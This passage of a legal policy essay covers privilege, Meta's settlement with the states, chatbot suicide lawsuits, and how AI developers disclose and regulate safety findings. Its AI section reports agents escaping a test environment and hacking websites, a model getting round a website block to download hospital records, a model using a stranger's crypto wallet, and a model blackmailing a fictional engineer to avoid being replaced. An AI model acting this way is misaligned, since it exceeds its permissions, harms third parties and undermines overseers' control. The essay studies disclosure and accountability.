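European law may also give less protection to legal review. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that, in a competition investigation, a company cannot claim privilege for communications with its in-house lawyers. If courts apply the same rule in DSA investigations, the Commission could read an in-house lawyer's instructions about a slide deck without having to decide whether they were legal or business advice.

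### Meta's settlement with the states

The agreement that ended the Oakland trial on August 26, 2026 gives an independent auditor more access to Meta's files than any outsider has had without suing the company. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. As Bansal and Hendrix quote the text, the auditor may see "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications" needed to judge whether Meta is carrying out the agreement. The auditor can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are "non-binding". The audits cover five years, although most of Meta's obligations last ten.

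The auditor gets only unprivileged material, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* explains. Suppose Meta's lawyers again remove figures on teenagers' exposure to self-harm content from a presentation. If the figures bear on one of the agreement's terms, the auditor could ask for both versions of the slides, but Meta could withhold the lawyers' messages about the removal, much as Magistrate Judge Kang allowed in January.

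Meta also makes the first decision about what is privileged. On August 24, the states' lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reports their argument that Meta could not have described the wrong legal standard in only one document. At the approval hearing two days later, she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege but approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) says a court should ask whether an agreement is fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. That test gave her little reason to refuse, because an agreement can pass it even if the judge would have liked stricter terms on privilege.

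The public will see much less than the auditor. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta must publish summaries, but it may leave out anything it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential", Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack note in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*. They find this troubling in a case about buried data.

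The terms that the parties and outside analysts have described do not require Meta to study whether its products cause depression or compulsive use, and they do not limit what lawyers may do to a study. The closest term is Meta's promise to regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences (Meta, 2026). But Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack report that the agreement defines harmful experiences as behavior that violates Meta's own rules, an approach that Arturo Bejar criticized inside the company.

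Meta also says the agreement will establish an independent research foundation, and that it will share data with the foundation from users who consent. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could not find this foundation among the agreement's obligations. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* welcomes the idea but questions how much freedom the researchers will have.

Cayce Savage testified that Meta avoided learning which users were under 13 because the knowledge would create legal obligations. The settlement now requires Meta to build a prototype that predicts which users are under 13 and to report its performance to the auditor. In return, according to ComplexDiscovery, the participating attorneys general gave up children's-privacy claims over data that Meta keeps only to find and remove these users. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on that release.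 The release does not bind the Federal Trade Commission, but the duty also depends on the Commission keeping its current enforcement policy. The arrangement also means more data collection. Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, objects that every user, adult or minor, will have to go through age estimation.

Research on mental health has no such protection. The privacy group EPIC points out that the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. An opponent will be able to obtain the next study of depression just as easily. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that individuals and school districts can still sue, and ComplexDiscovery expects them to also seek the records Meta creates for the auditor. According to the California Attorney General, the agreement also bars Meta from making misleading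 statements about its safety features, which gives Meta a reason either to test those features before praising them or to stop praising them.

Supporters of the Meta settlement emphasize the independent auditor most. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers regard the audit as a key element, and that New Mexico did not get comparable enforcement terms in its court order. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School calls the settlement "paradigm-shifting" in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, defends the settlement more modestly, arguing that a settlement is a compromise in which nobody gets everything.

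In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Emory University law professor Matthew Lawrence called the deal a "Trojan horse" for self-regulation, with no real disclosure of harm and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data. He had spent only an hour on the agreement, and he was wrong about the data, since the auditor can examine it. His criticism of disclosure is stronger. An auditor could confirm that Meta blocks teenagers after midnight, as promised, without learning anything about how the feed affects them before then. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* is more hopeful, because the auditor will set or approve the methods for judging Meta's progress. Those methods could measure whether the changes help teenagers as well as whether Meta made them.

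### Separating each rule from other changes

It is hard to credit or blame any of these rules for what followed, because other things changed at about the same time.

| Rule | What else changed | What this makes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reports, 1976 | Airliners had to carry equipment that warns pilots of approaching ground | Whether the reports reduced crashes into mountains |
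| Medical peer-review privileges | Many states also limited malpractice suits | Whether doctors became more open because of secrecy or because they faced less liability |
| Registration of drug trials, from 2000 | Ordinary heart care improved, and from 2005 leading journals refused unregistered trials | How much of the fall in positive results was due to registration |
| Digital Services Act, from 2023 | The same platforms faced thousands of American lawsuits | Whether a new safety feature was a response to Brussels or to a jury |

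Studies also tend to measure whatever is easiest to count, such as error reports. An increase in reports could mean that nurses have become more candid or that patients are suffering more errors.

The environmental audit privilege laws offer the best comparison because only some states adopted them, while federal pollution law applied everywhere. The privilege had little visible effect. States that adopted it may have differed in other ways, but if fear of disclosure had been the main obstacle to auditing, the privilege's effect should have been easier to find. Florida could provide a more direct test of *Bredice*. In 2004 its voters gave patients access to records of harmful medical incidents, including many that peer-review law had kept secret. Researchers could compare how often and how frankly hospitals in Florida and neighboring states reviewed deaths before and after the vote.

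The evidence about legal duties is stronger, because the same problem appears in fields with little else in common. Chemical companies held back thousands of reports, most trial sponsors missed their deadline, and platforms left their most useful numbers out of their risk assessments. Regulators had rarely punished anyone in the first two cases, and the Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine. Weak enforcement is therefore a likely cause, but heavy fines wouldn't necessarily produce good research, because a company can meet a reporting deadline with a study of the wrong question.

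Meta's settlement may eventually allow a comparison of protected and unprotected research within one company. Meta has protection from many state claims when it studies which users are under 13, but not when it studies whether Instagram worsens depression. If the age research grows and the depression research shrinks, the protection may be the reason. But Meta has also been ordered to do the age research, and an auditor checks it, which could explain the same result.

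## Safety research inside AI companies

Like platforms, AI companies study whether their products hurt users. They also study whether their models do dangerous things that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a website to finish a task. The evidence about Meta's lawyers applies most directly to research on teenagers' use of chatbots, where the lawsuits resemble the social media cases. It applies less to research on dangerous model behavior, partly because AI companies have published many of their own failures.

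### Young people who use chatbots

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in separate state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack.

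The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The states will therefore want whatever OpenAI's staff wrote about the chatbot's alleged harms to children.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury saw the companies' files. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one by a Canadian mother.

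The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the 377 figure is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger without any researcher writing a report. A company could avoid creating such records by switching the software off, but would then lose its best chance to intervene.

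In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published some of what it knew. It estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders rated 91 percent of the answers acceptable, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

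These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. The estimate combined all ages, so it does not show how many children were at risk. Because such conversations are rare, even a small error rate in the software that finds them could change the total greatly.

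Still, a company determined to avoid proof of what it knew would be unlikely to announce such a number while a family was suing it over a suicide. OpenAI may have expected the number to come out anyway, or thought that publishing it would help it defend against later claims of deception. Its lawyers' advice is not public.

Families suing over a chatbot also depend less on the company's research than families suing over a social media feed, because a teenager's account usually contains the whole conversation and a jury can read it. By Wagner's reasoning, OpenAI would gain little by not studying how ChatGPT answers suicidal teenagers. It could gain more by not studying slow effects, such as whether months of daily use make teenagers lonelier, because transcripts can't show them.

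OpenAI has studied that question in adults. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or talked and what they discussed, but not how long they used it, so lonely people may simply have used ChatGPT more. To settle this, OpenAI would need to assign the amount of use at random, much as Meta planned to do in Project Mercury.

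In another case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Internal research matters much more to the states' claims, because they concern what OpenAI knew about its product in general rather than about a single user.

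Nothing public so far shows a lawyer at OpenAI or Character.AI blocking or rewriting a study of young users. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because lawyers' advice can take years to become public. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, and Judge Williams described the lawyers' advice in her order two years later. The eight states sued OpenAI less than two months ago.

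### Models that misbehave

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company later set up a public page for such incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June.

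In one case, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data. The model found a way around the block and downloaded 24 years of records, although doubts about whether this was ethical appeared several times in its written reasoning. A second model that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something on June 26, and OpenAI did not discover this until September.

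OpenAI didn't know about three of the four cases it added in October until August or September, which points to poor monitoring rather than suppression, although a company can also choose not to look. OpenAI's handling of a German wiki is more troubling. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), the company knew for months that its agents had hijacked the site but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. Outside researchers also found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026).

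There is no public evidence that lawyers caused these delays. A lawyer could have advised waiting, but so could a security engineer who wanted to fix the problem first. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

Staying ignorant of this kind of harm is also a poor legal strategy, because the owner of a hacked website has its own server records. In September OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026)) and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026)). It has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. These changes give investigators more information to request.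 The threat of lawsuits has evidently not stopped OpenAI from collecting it, though outsiders had already exposed so much that collecting less would have been hard to defend.

### The dismissals and the federal investigation

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on October 1, looks more like the disputes at Meta. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

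Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

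Parts of both accounts could be true. A company can invite an evaluator in and still have good reasons to withhold some details. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help an attacker. The messages and the rules the researchers had at the time would show whether OpenAI applied those rules fairly.

Neither side says that lawyers changed or stopped a study. METR had published its report on the break-in in late August, so the firings did not keep it from the public. The researchers' main warning is about later work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That is plausible, and such fear could discourage research even if OpenAI's reason for the firings was sound.

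The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Asking for marketing and safety records together makes sense if the agency suspects deception.

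On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that either company's lawyers have hidden research.

### Testing a model under privilege

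Some American law firms advise developers to run their most sensitive tests under attorney-client privilege. The company's outside lawyer, rather than its safety team, hires the testers and asks them to help with a legal question, such as whether a chatbot's answers to teenagers could break a consumer protection law. The testers report only to the lawyer, who uses the results to advise the company. The privilege can cover an expert whose help a lawyer needs to give advice, a rule that courts usually trace to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), where the expert was an accountant. A company that expects a lawsuit can also claim work-product protection.

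Courts have ruled on investigations commissioned through lawyers in cases about stolen data. After hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Mandiant had already been working for Capital One on similar terms, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit.

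In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation it had run to help its lawyers. Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes.

Most safety tests of AI models resemble Capital One's report. A developer has to test a model to decide whether to release it, so it would struggle to show that the main purpose was legal advice. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, including San Francisco's, apply the primary-purpose test, so failing to show this would defeat the privilege. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's view that lawyers' comments on ongoing research are business advice would make privilege even harder to claim. A company has a better chance of keeping a test privileged if the test answers a narrow legal question and the company's safety team separately runs its own tests and keeps the results.

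Even a successful privilege claim over a company's tests of its AI model would protect less than a claim over a survey of teenagers such as MYST, which nobody can repeat with the teenagers of 2023. The privilege doesn't cover how the model behaves, so if the company has kept the model, a court could let an opponent's expert run similar tests.

Privilege also makes it harder to act on the results. The more engineers use a confidential report to redesign a model, the more the report looks like a business document. Giving the report to METR, another developer or a government agency may waive the privilege, but a company usually loses work-product protection only if it gives the material to an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will get it. Publishing a favorable summary is also risky, because a judge may decide that fairness requires releasing the rest.

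Keeping safety findings secret under legal privilege could do real harm. If testers find a new way to make a model help someone build a weapon, other developers need to know quickly, because their models may have the same weakness. In medicine and aviation, legally protected reports at least go to an outside body that can warn others.

### Rules that change the incentive

Several recent laws require developers to look for some dangers, or to report them, whatever their lawyers would prefer.

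| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers report on new frontier models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
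| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Makers of the most advanced models report on each one to the Commission's AI Office, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, and keep records for ten years |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and report how often they refer users to crisis services |

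SB 53 makes it harder for developers to avoid research but lets them choose much of the method. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its strictest requirements on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

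A chatbot that worsened one teenager's depression would fall far below that threshold, and most of OpenAI's 19 cases probably would too. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 243 is therefore more relevant to research on young users. Its duty to measure suicidal ideation is close to the duty to know in the worked example, although OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

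SB 53 also has a useful rule about redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from its published framework and reports, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If a similar rule had applied to Instagram's slides, Adam Mosseri would have known that information had been removed.

In October, a federal task force co-chaired by the head of the Federal Trade Commission announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. A strict deadline gives lawyers less time to soften a report, but it applies only once the company has noticed the incident.

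Whistleblower law protects far fewer disclosures than the public debate about the OpenAI firings might suggest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. SB 53 adds protection for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A researcher who took the same evidence to METR on her own initiative would probably have no protection.

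Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect reports to federal authorities and within the company.

Proposals for a legal safe harbor differ in whom they protect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The EU code contains a similar promise for independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. These promises make outside research safer, but they do not protect a developer's own findings from people who sue the developer.

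Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish details about how their models work. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have helped developers in court if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. Both bills reward openness or outside review, but neither is limited to research. A narrower law could reduce damages only for a harm that the developer found itself, reported promptly to a regulator and fixed. That would resemble the jury's approach in the worked example, which treated a cheap fix as reasonable care, and it would have the same weakness when the fix is expensive.

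### How AI companies differ from platforms

AI developers publish unflattering test results far more readily than platforms do. With each important new model, most major developers release a system card that describes how they tested the model and what went wrong. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. In one version of the test, it did so in 84 percent of runs.

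Competition partly explains this candor, since businesses want to know whether they can trust a model with their files and many researchers prefer to work for a developer that takes safety seriously. The results have also been fairly safe to publish because the tests involved fictional people, such as the engineer, and no real victim who could sue. A study showing that a chatbot made real teenagers more depressed would carry much more legal risk, so system cards are a poor guide to whether AI companies would publish such a study.

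Even results about misbehaving models may become riskier to publish. The eight states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Their lawyers can read OpenAI's published reports about such agents without waiting for discovery.

Outside evaluators are another check that platforms mostly lack. Anthropic said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, six days of access, which critics thought was too little. Evaluators who need a company's invitation can see only what the company agrees to show them. The company also chooses most of the tests in a system card, and readers cannot tell whether a lawyer softened a sentence or removed a figure.

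### Practices for developers

The Meta dispute suggests several records that a developer or others could use to prove whether the developer's lawyers had suppressed research.

The simplest record to keep is a complete set of drafts showing who made each change, because Magistrate Judge Kang's approach works only if the old versions survive. For model tests, a developer should also keep the prompts, the grader's instructions, the full logs, including the model's written reasoning, and the exact version of the model, without which the test can't be repeated.

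A log of lawyers' edits should identify the passage, the person and the type of concern, such as privacy, security or legal wording, without repeating the legal advice. If a tester writes that a model "sabotaged" its monitoring software in 3 of 200 runs, a lawyer might reasonably prefer "switched off", because "sabotaged" implies intent. The log would record the new wording, and the figure would stay. If the lawyer also wanted the figure moved to an appendix, the log would record that too. Only researchers should be able to change a result, but lawyers who disagree can write a separate opinion.

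Developers should also keep a register of all proposed studies, including those that managers refuse or researchers withdraw, so they can answer critics better than Meta did with its count of 180 studies.

Researchers need a way to reach the board when their findings do not reach executives intact. Under SB 53, large developers must already give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Developers could expand this system to cover harm to users and disputes over edits, and let researchers attach their original drafts. The three former OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, but only after they had lost their jobs. Lawyers may object that reports to directors are often not privileged. In the Target case,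 the court ordered the company to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board.

Before an outside evaluator arrives, the company should also put in writing what staff may share and who can approve exceptions. This would protect secrets and make it harder to punish a researcher afterward under a vague rule.

All these records would help opponents in court, and the register of refused studies would probably help them most. If only one developer kept such records, it could end up with more damaging files than a competitor that wrote nothing down. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same records from every large developer and inspecting a random sample.
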